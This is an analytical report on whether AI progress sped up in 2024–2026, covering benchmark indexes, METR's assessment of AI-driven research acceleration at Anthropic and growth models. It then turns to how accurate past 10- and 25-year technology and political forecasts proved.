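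The ECI could have the same kind of artefact. Benchmark developers replace tests that models have mastered, and many of the newer tests cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The index would then increasingly measure what these models do best. Epoch's formula corrects for benchmarks that separate models more sharply, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape.

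There is some evidence against this explanation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* left out the short tasks and found that the horizon grew between 2023 and 2025 at a rate within 11 per cent of the rate since 2019. If the join had badly distorted the trend, the two rates should have differed more. But that comparison ended in early 2025, before most of the fast growth, and it did not test for a bend in 2024. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no change of tests, shows no acceleration. That result fits the artefact explanation, but it fits Epoch's explanation and the shortage of early data equally well.

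A shared artefact could therefore explain part of the change in slope. It is less likely to explain the jump, because o1-mini and the older models it overtook were released within months of each other and tested on much the same benchmarks.

### Progress on tasks that a computer can check

Even if the break in these measures is real, it may not extend to everything AI models do. The three measures with faster progress consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers to such tasks, which makes the tasks well suited to reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately worked to improve on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

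METR's tasks have the same limitation. They are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over time. METR reports that AI models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Lower scores don't rule out faster improvement, though, because models can start from a lower level and still improve at the same rate.

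METR has also estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the lengths of the horizons differ. This is evidence that progress extends beyond software, but it doesn't show that growth sped up in those fields in 2024. Showing that would require enough results from before and after that year to compare growth rates.

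## Did AI progress speed up again in 2025 and 2026?

Progress sped up after 2023 on three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested, mostly when reasoning models arrived. The question of another speedup came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, from a new family above its Opus models. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through the company's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, which came later, scored close to that line.

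### One model above the line

Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the AECI, so Mythos Preview was about four and a half months ahead of schedule. That lead can come from a jump, a slope change or a mixture of the two:

lead = J + Δt,

where J is the size of the jump, Δ the rise in points gained per year, and t the time since the slope changed. One model gives one equation with three unknowns. Even if the forecaster assumes that any slope change began in October 2025, half a year earlier, many combinations of J and Δ give exactly 5.8.

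| Explanation | Jump | Rise in yearly gain | Lead over the old line ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump only | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Half and half | 2.9 | 5.8 | 63.8 |
| Slope change only | 0 | 11.6 | 121.8 |

A second model helps only if it belongs to the same series. After a pure jump, later models should stay 5.8 points above the old line, and after a slope change they should rise further above it. Opus 4.7 did neither, which suggests that Mythos Preview was a lucky result or that its family scores higher at any given date. If the families differ, each has its own trend, and Opus 4.7 shows little about how fast the upper one rises. A forecaster who fits only record-setting models drops Opus 4.7 because it scored below Mythos Preview. The answer therefore depends largely on which models the forecaster includes.

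### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the group behind the time-horizon measure, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR's findings at length, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

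METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. As expected, this range is wider than the 95 per cent interval, which does not include uncertainty about the method.

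| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI in Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (possibly 1.3 or 3) |

The starting date adds more uncertainty. If anyone chose October 2025 because the points seemed to steepen there, the interval is too narrow. A Chow test fails for the same reason when someone picks the break date from the chart.

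Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and that METR warned the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. According to a German reprint of its text, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also lists reasons why the speed-up might be underestimated. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

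METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. This makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one.

### How much came from AI help?

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. That leaves better methods, better data and more or faster research. METR attributes most of the current speed-up, tentatively about 80 per cent, to AI help with research. If the total is 1.9 times the old pace, that share is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI help.

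METR reached that figure partly by ruling out other causes, so it depends on METR having thought of them all. Staff reports can't settle whether the figure is right. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

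A twelvefold gain for individuals is nevertheless compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the work that limits progress by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest alone. The overall speed-up is

1/(1 − p + p/12),

which equals 2 when p is about 55 per cent. If the factor was 6 a few months earlier, with the same p, the company was already working at 1.83 times its old pace. Doubling what each employee gets from AI then adds less than a tenth to the company's speed. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the total only to 2.2, because the other 45 per cent of the work would take as long as before.

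### Unreleased models

The case against a one-time jump with Mythos depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. thezvi concedes that without these models, a forecaster can argue that progress jumped with Mythos and then continued at the old rate. A single jump no longer fits once they are included, because the points continue to move further from the old trend line. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document because it includes the new internal models.

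These extra points may add less information than the same number of independent observations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that each came from the same initial training run as the public model with its date. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, each pair is closer to one observation than to two.

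A forecaster who combines public and internal models also needs to date them all at the same stage of development, because companies finish training a model before they release it. Suppose the forecaster dates old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, two months before release. If the latest model finished training a year after an older one was released and is 29 points above it, progress appears to be 29 points a year. Measured from release to release, the gap is 14 months and progress is about 25 points a year. Compared with an old rate of 15 points a year, the speed-up falls from about 1.9 times to about 1.7 times.

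### Evidence the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate, but they can't examine much of the material that persuaded METR's staff. But METR writes that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

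Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

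Both organisations have incentives that could bias their judgments. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome signs of fast progress. But fast progress also brings the company closer to thresholds in its own safety policy. METR depends on companies for access to their models, but it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It contradicted Anthropic by finding that the company's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

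### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was the same one OpenAI had in 2024, not a second acceleration of AI progress. On this account, the speed-up looks new in a chart of Anthropic's models alone because it reached Anthropic later.

If catch-up were the whole explanation, progress across all companies' best models should not have sped up after October 2025. METR estimates that it sped up by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone. Including other companies' models therefore removes about half of the measured speed-up, as the catch-up explanation predicts. The remaining half is uncertain, because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method.

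The timing fits less well. Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so a speed-up from reasoning models could have begun well before October. Anthropic may have needed more time to use reinforcement learning effectively, but assuming such a delay makes the explanation harder to test unless its supporters can show separately when the company's use of it improved.

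The comparison between companies also depends on the index. Epoch's line for reasoning models from all companies rises by 14 points a year, about half the recent rate for Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation for the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics counts for more at the upper end of Epoch's. If agentic coding sped up and mathematics did not, both indexes could be accurate measures of different skills. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because he expects coding skills to matter more for AI research.

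### A jump and a smaller slope change

According to dprkay, a jump and a slope change can happen together. dprkay expected a substantial jump with Mythos, then a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's staff used the model in their own work. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but dprkay says that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well. dprkay also redrew METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only and with Opus models only.

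If the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, this reading gives roughly 25 a year after the jump, compared with METR's 29. METR's figure is higher because a line without a jump has to rise more steeply across the gap between the families to reach the Mythos models, just as Epoch's bent line had to steepen early to reach the first reasoning models. Over ten years, the difference of 4 points a year would add up to 40 points, far more than the 5.8-point lead that started the argument.

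The extra jump requires an extra coefficient, and dprkay chose both the jump and the groups of models after seeing the chart. But a larger model family arrived on a known date, so a forecaster could have proposed a jump at that date without looking at the scores.

### Slower gains at work

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how fast AI becomes useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author Ramez Naam examines data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's time horizons suggest, and that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than implied by METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast AI progress.

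The slower growth is the stronger part of Naam's argument, because the lower level alone does not contradict METR's growth rate. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, the rate since 2023 in Poleg's data, it should nearly double in the four months from June to October. If it doubles every 89 days, it should grow about 2.6-fold. A nearly flat series would differ clearly from both, if staff used the models on comparable tasks in the two months.

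The recorded success rate may not rise even when models improve, because people tend to give better models harder work. For example, suppose a model's success rate on four-hour tasks rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and staff respond by giving it only the four-hour tasks it used to fail. The recorded rate may then not rise at all. Only about one or two major models appear in four months, so a single disappointing release could also dominate a result from that period.

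Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence and METR's therefore concern different companies and different kinds of work. Progress on well-specified tasks could have doubled at Anthropic while OpenAI's staff saw modest gains in their daily research. If so, a forecaster interested in how AI will affect the economy should give Naam's series more weight, and one interested in benchmark scores should prefer the AECI.

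### What pretraining loss could add

Companies can measure progress by pretraining loss, which does not depend on a changing mix of benchmarks. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. Because the loss usually falls smoothly and predictably as a company uses more computing power, the company can separate the gains from better methods from those due to larger training runs.

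Suppose a company needed nine units of computing power to reach a certain loss in 2024, three in 2025 and one in 2026. Its methods became three times as efficient each year, so progress in pretraining did not accelerate, whatever happened to its models' benchmark scores. If it had instead needed half a unit in 2026, efficiency would have grown sixfold that year, and progress would have accelerated.

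If the AECI sped up while pretraining efficiency kept to its steady trend, that would suggest the acceleration came from the later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning. The acceleration might then be concentrated in work that a computer can check. If both sped up, a change in the research process would be more plausible. Loss can't replace the AECI, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company also has to measure every model's loss on the same text, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

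METR had access to Anthropic's past data on the efficiency and strength of its models in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of this data, and the public case relies mainly on the AECI.

### Does knowing the cause help?

Knowing what caused an apparent speed-up can help forecasters when the data alone are inconclusive. If they know when a new method arrived, they can test for a break at that date, which has a lower threshold than testing for a break at an unknown date. Knowing what the method does can also show whether its effect should last.

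There is no such date for AI help, because Anthropic's staff adopted it gradually. METR also believes that other causes played a large role in the speed-up of late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later. The cause that might sustain faster progress may therefore not be the one that started it. Suppose other improvements at first added 60 per cent to the old pace and AI help added 30 per cent, and a year later the figures were 20 and 70. Progress would be 1.9 times as fast as before at both dates, so the index would show a clean slope change even though AI help had largely replaced the other improvements. Whether progress sped up further would then depend on the growth of AI help, which the index cannot show separately.

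Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company counts acceleration as "dramatic" when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted parts. The central estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold, but comparing progress with an unusually slow earlier period would make the threshold easier to cross. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

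### When AI help compounds

Whether it compounds depends on two opposing forces. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement is usually harder to find, as chip companies discovered when they needed 18 times as many researchers to keep density growing at the same rate. A simple growth model puts the two together:

g = HR/A^β.

Here A is the efficiency of a company's AI methods and g its growth rate. R is research effort without AI help, including computing power for experiments, and H is the factor by which AI help multiplies it. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI help grows with efficiency, so that H = A^φ, and R grows at a constant rate n. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

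growth rate of g = n + (φ − β)g.

Without AI help, φ is zero, and progress settles at the rate n/β. If φ is above zero but below β, progress speeds up and then settles at the higher rate n/(β − φ), so AI help produces a lasting slope change. If φ equals β, the growth rate grows exponentially, and if φ exceeds β, A follows a path that becomes infinite at a finite date, much like the hyperbolas fitted to world output.

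AI can also multiply research effort just once, as a coding assistant would if every researcher adopted it and it never got better. Progress is faster for a while, but researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, and the old rate gradually returns. The table shows the pace of progress relative to the old rate if R doubles every year.

| AI help | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
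|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles research effort once | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Grows with efficiency, φ half of β | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 |
| Grows with efficiency, φ equal to β | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

After one year, progress is 1.33 times its old rate in both of the first two rows, but it is slowing in one and speeding up in the other. The one-off doubling eventually leaves the company just one year ahead of its old path, so it amounts to a jump spread over several years. If φ is half of β, the pace never rises above twice the old rate. A measured doubling could therefore be a fading gain, a lasting change in slope or an early stage of runaway growth.

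The share of research that AI can do matters more than its speed at the work it already does. If people still do 45 per cent of the work that limits progress, H can't rise above 2.2, and the compounding stops unless AI takes over more kinds of work. METR learned that AI currently speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. It found no evidence of major limits from algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it is not confident in this assessment, which changed several times during the study. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if those limits don't appear and AI help grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research.

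Time horizons could accelerate even if AI research does not speed up. Todd reports that many people expect a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks to also manage tasks of several months. The horizon would then grow faster and faster even if the underlying capabilities improved at a constant rate. A steepening METR curve would therefore be weak evidence that AI's help with research is compounding.

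### What would separate the readings

The clearest evidence would be the AECI scores of several new Mythos models after October 2026, compared only with each other. If there was a jump without a change in slope, scores should rise by about 15 points a year from the new, higher level. The yearly gain should be roughly 25 points on dprkay's mixed reading and 29 on METR's line. It should keep rising if AI help compounds, but drift back towards 15 if that help was a one-off improvement.

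If new models scatter around their trend by 2 points and the errors are independent, six models spread evenly over a year would give the slope a standard error of 2.4 points a year. A forecaster could then distinguish a yearly gain of 15 points from one of 25, but not 25 from 29. Eleven models over two years would reduce the standard error to just under one point, enough to distinguish all three rates. Detecting a further acceleration would be harder, because the forecaster has to compare the slopes of two years. With six models in each year, the difference between the slopes has a standard error of about 3.4, so the yearly gain would have to rise from 29 to about 36 for the increase to exceed two standard errors.

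The scatter may grow, however. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Other companies' progress can separately test why Anthropic sped up. If Anthropic was only catching up, its rate of progress should settle near its rivals' rate, which should stay the same. If AI help with research caused the speedup, rivals should also speed up as AI takes over a similar share of their research, probably at different dates. A forecaster would have to record that share before looking at the benchmark scores. Otherwise, the forecaster would again be choosing the dates from the same data they are supposed to explain.

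## How accurate have forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead been?

Few good records exist of how 25-year forecasts turn out, because each one takes 25 years to check. The most careful test concerns world politics. The evidence on technology comes mostly from books and reports written in the 1960s and 1970s about the year 2000.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely certain political changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In both years the forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. In 1997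 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as a new border between Russia and Ukraine or the break-up of Canada.

Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or written on the subject, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The last column of the table shows the score for giving every question a probability equal to the share of events that happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

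| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Experts | Non-experts | Same probability for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

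Errors grow with the horizon, partly because the events become more common. When only 2 per cent of events happen, a forecaster who always says no scores well. Comparing each score with the last column is therefore fairer. The experts' error on nuclear weapons was about a third of the figure in that column at ten years and half at 25. On borders, both groups' error was about 64 per cent of the figure at ten years and 88 per cent at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage over it.

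*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues' reply to three commentators, adds a measure of roughly how often the forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. For the nuclear experts, this fell only from 98 per cent for forecasts five years ahead to 97 per cent for those 25 years ahead. It fell from 93 to 89 per cent for the non-experts, and from 86 to 75 per cent on borders.

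The nuclear result depends on India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. The experts had given each country a 71 to 75 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, compared with 51 to 54 per cent from the non-experts. The experts also gave Iran a 52 per cent chance. They remain more accurate than the non-experts if Iran is counted as a nuclear power, but their lead shrinks somewhat if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya are counted too.

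The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested to Tetlock and colleagues that expertise helps when an event has regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. Building a nuclear bomb takes certain technical means and a strong motive, whereas borders change for many local reasons. This explanation fits the results, but he proposed it after seeing them.

The forecasters also had trouble with the way risk accumulates over time. If the chance of an event is 10 per cent in every five-year period, it is

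1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10 per cent or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. Someone who makes the same mistake about a break in a technological trend will give it too low a probability over 25 years, even with a good estimate for the first five.

### Are slow political questions a guide to technology?

To give the forecasters a chance, Tetlock and colleagues looked for events that happen to between 5 and 25 per cent of the candidates over 25 years. As a result, "nothing will change" was the right answer to 88 per cent of the nuclear questions and 77 per cent of the border questions, even at the longest horizon. That answer would nearly always be wrong for a technology that has improved by 5 per cent a year for decades. The forecaster has to predict how much it will improve, and a small error in the yearly rate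 compounds.

Forecasters of technology also have to come up with the possible inventions to consider. Anyone in 1988 could list the countries that might build a nuclear bomb, but a list of future inventions omits any that the forecaster can't imagine.

An older study suggests that the findings about political forecasts don't apply well to technology. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of no change were no more accurate than predictions of change, and specialists in a technology were no better at forecasting it than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects on society were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

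### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a military strategist turned forecaster, and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges from industry and universities to assess the list. They judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no more than half were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, defence, materials and health.

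Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45 per cent of the forecasts were accurate overall. Judges scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for one that made them wonder what its authors had been thinking. An average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business scored best, and those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives scored worst. The judges disagreed a lot about vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

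Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. They also gave odds implying probabilities of up to 83 per cent for a second list of 25 less likely innovations, so they must have put the first hundred above 83 per cent. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, although they wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular part of the future.

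Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, analyzed another collection and also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not determine why from their data. Albright recommends looking for lasting trends in an underlying technology, where falling costs attract more people who improve it further. Chips fit that description, but so did aircraft in 1967, after decades of rising speeds. The advice is therefore hard to use without a way to tell which trends will last.

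### Forecasts from sixteen reports

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a larger study that also covers population, energy and the economy. The study used 761 usable forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports by organisations such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. The researchers could check 435 of them, and 35 per cent of those succeeded. If all the unchecked forecasts had failed, the success rate across all 761 would be 20 per cent.

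A forecast that gave no range of dates counted as a success if its predicted date was early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length.

| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Error allowed on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 3 years |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 3.3 to 6 years |
| Over 20 years | 260 | 36% | more than 6 years |

The success rate hardly changes with the horizon, but longer forecasts were allowed larger errors. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, and a 25-year forecast to within seven and a half. The table therefore shows that errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, not that the longer forecasts were as accurate as the shorter ones.

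Mullins concludes that every forecasting method did better than guessing, which she calculates would succeed 21 per cent of the time. The statistical test doesn't support this, because it could show only that a method was worse than guessing. When it didn't show that, Mullins took the method to be better. Forecasts from panels of experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time and forecasts about the economy 19 per cent, both below the rate for guessing. Forecasts about technology did clearly better than guessing, succeeding 37 per cent of the time.

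Extrapolating numerical trends was the most successful of the widely used methods, with 49 per cent of its forecasts correct. But the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the subject, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, and nearly all the numerical trends came from three reports. Accuracy differed greatly among those three reports, with 68 per cent of forecasts correct in NASA's *Outlook for Space* but only 20 per cent in a United Nations report on agriculture.

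Among the RAND experts' forecasts that had come true by the time of the study, the events happened on average about six years earlier than predicted. That average leaves out the two-thirds of forecasts that had not come true. Measuring only the events that happened can therefore make forecasters look too cautious even when most of what they expected did not happen.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

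Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, found it hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he writes that he doesn't find the study's guessing baseline convincing, and that most other collections of old forecasts have similar problems.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. The RAND experts predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, a 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000 is easy to compare with the actual level of about 370. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right figures. Checking a prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 requires deciding where each city ends, and the researchers found no counts for exactly that year.

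Hardly any of the forecasters said how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for a forecaster who claimed 50 per cent confidence, but a poor one for a forecaster who claimed 90. The forecasts also usually lack a simple baseline for comparison, which would show how hard the questions were. A correct forecast shows little skill if the question was easy, such as whether the world would have more than five billion people ten years after 2019.

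Muehlhauser adds that most forecasters didn't expect anyone to check their work, so they had little reason to aim for accuracy. The studies also can't show which forecasting methods caused which results, because the researchers didn't assign methods at random. People who forecast today may have practised estimating probabilities, so they may be less overconfident than Kahn and Wiener were.

These objections weaken pessimistic conclusions as much as optimistic ones. A 35 per cent success rate could be impressive for difficult, specific forecasts and poor for easy ones.

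### Who does the marking

The futurist Andy Hines reports that Kurzweil counted 78 per cent of his own predictions as correct, 3 per cent as wrong and the rest as close. Hines and his colleagues had scored about 67 per cent on their own forecasts. Given these figures, he wondered why Albright's judges had been so much harsher on Kahn and Wiener, so he scored the hundred innovations himself, as strictly as he could. He found that 49 per cent had clearly happened by 2000, almost the same share as the judges had found.

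Kahn and Wiener got 49 per cent of their predictions right and another 25 per cent came close, so their score rises to 74 per cent if near misses count. That increase is almost as large as the gap between their 49 per cent and Kurzweil's score. Kurzweil marked different predictions, so his higher score could come from better forecasting, easier questions or more lenient marking.

Numerical forecasts are easier for other people to check. For example, Kurzweil's formula for computing power per dollar gave a figure for 2023 that was about a hundred times too high.

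### When the pace changes

Kahn and Wiener wrote in 1967, six years before US productivity growth fell from about 3 per cent a year to 1.5. A forecaster who extended the old rate from 1967 would have overestimated productivity in 2000 by about 39 per cent. Faster growth after 1995 stopped that error from growing but didn't reverse it. Similar slowdowns may explain part of Kahn and Wiener's record in other fields, since anyone who extended the mid-century pace of progress in transport, materials and medicine would have expected far more progress by 2000 than occurred.

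If so, many of the hundred forecasts failed because they shared an assumption about the pace of progress, so they were not independent tests.

The pace of progress in computing also changed after 1967, but the changes offset each other. In Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a calculation fell by an average of 44 log points a year between 1945 and 1965. The table shows how accurate a forecaster would have been by extending that rate from 1965.

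| Year | Forecast fall in cost since 1965 (log points) | Actual fall (log points) | Forecast of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 440 | 360 | 2.2 times too high |
| 1985 | 880 | 580 | 20 times too high |
| 1995 | 1,320 | 1,320 | correct |
| 2000 | 1,540 | 1,625 | 2.3 times too low |

The forecast looked like a failure after 20 years but was right after 30, though the exact match in 1995 was luck. A forecaster who abandoned it in 1985 and extended the previous decade's rate of 22 log points a year would have been too low by a factor of about 1,300 in 2000. Using the average rate since 1945 would have reduced the error to a factor of about 145.

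The long-run average was therefore a better guide than the recent rate for computing in 1985, but a worse one for productivity in 1973, because productivity then grew slowly for 22 years. Anyone who relied on the kind of stable base rate that Tetlock and colleagues describe would have been misled. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable.

### What an early miss shows

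AI forecasters have already had to deal with a possible change of pace. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026 than METR estimated at Anthropic, though that estimate is too uncertain to prove him wrong.

If he was wrong, that would suggest that his range was too narrow and that he should start his next forecast from a faster current pace. It would not show whether a 25-year forecast by the same method will be too low. The computing forecast, for example, was too high in 1975 and 1985 but too low by 2000.

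Many short-run misses can also be weaker evidence than they seem. If forecasters underestimate the scores on a hundred AI benchmarks two years ahead, the cause may be a single misjudgement about the pace of progress. If this shared misjudgement accounts for half the variance of the errors, the hundred forecasts give about as much information on the average error as two independent ones.

Benchmark scores also don't settle when a broader milestone will arrive. In 1964, RAND's experts predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. By then computing had become millions of times cheaper and a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but Muehlhauser asks whether winning at chess would be enough to fulfill the prediction. A forecaster could therefore underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about the date of general AI. The forecaster could even move that date later while scores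 rise quickly, if the remaining obstacles lie in work the benchmarks don't test.

Short-run accuracy is still some guide to long-run accuracy. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, the forecasters who were more accurate at five years also lost accuracy more slowly afterwards. When the researchers extrapolated these trends, they found that the nuclear experts would still beat a 50–50 guess after a hundred years, while the border forecasts would be no better than one soon after 50 years. These projections are based on only three horizons and assume that the world keeps changing at much the same rate.

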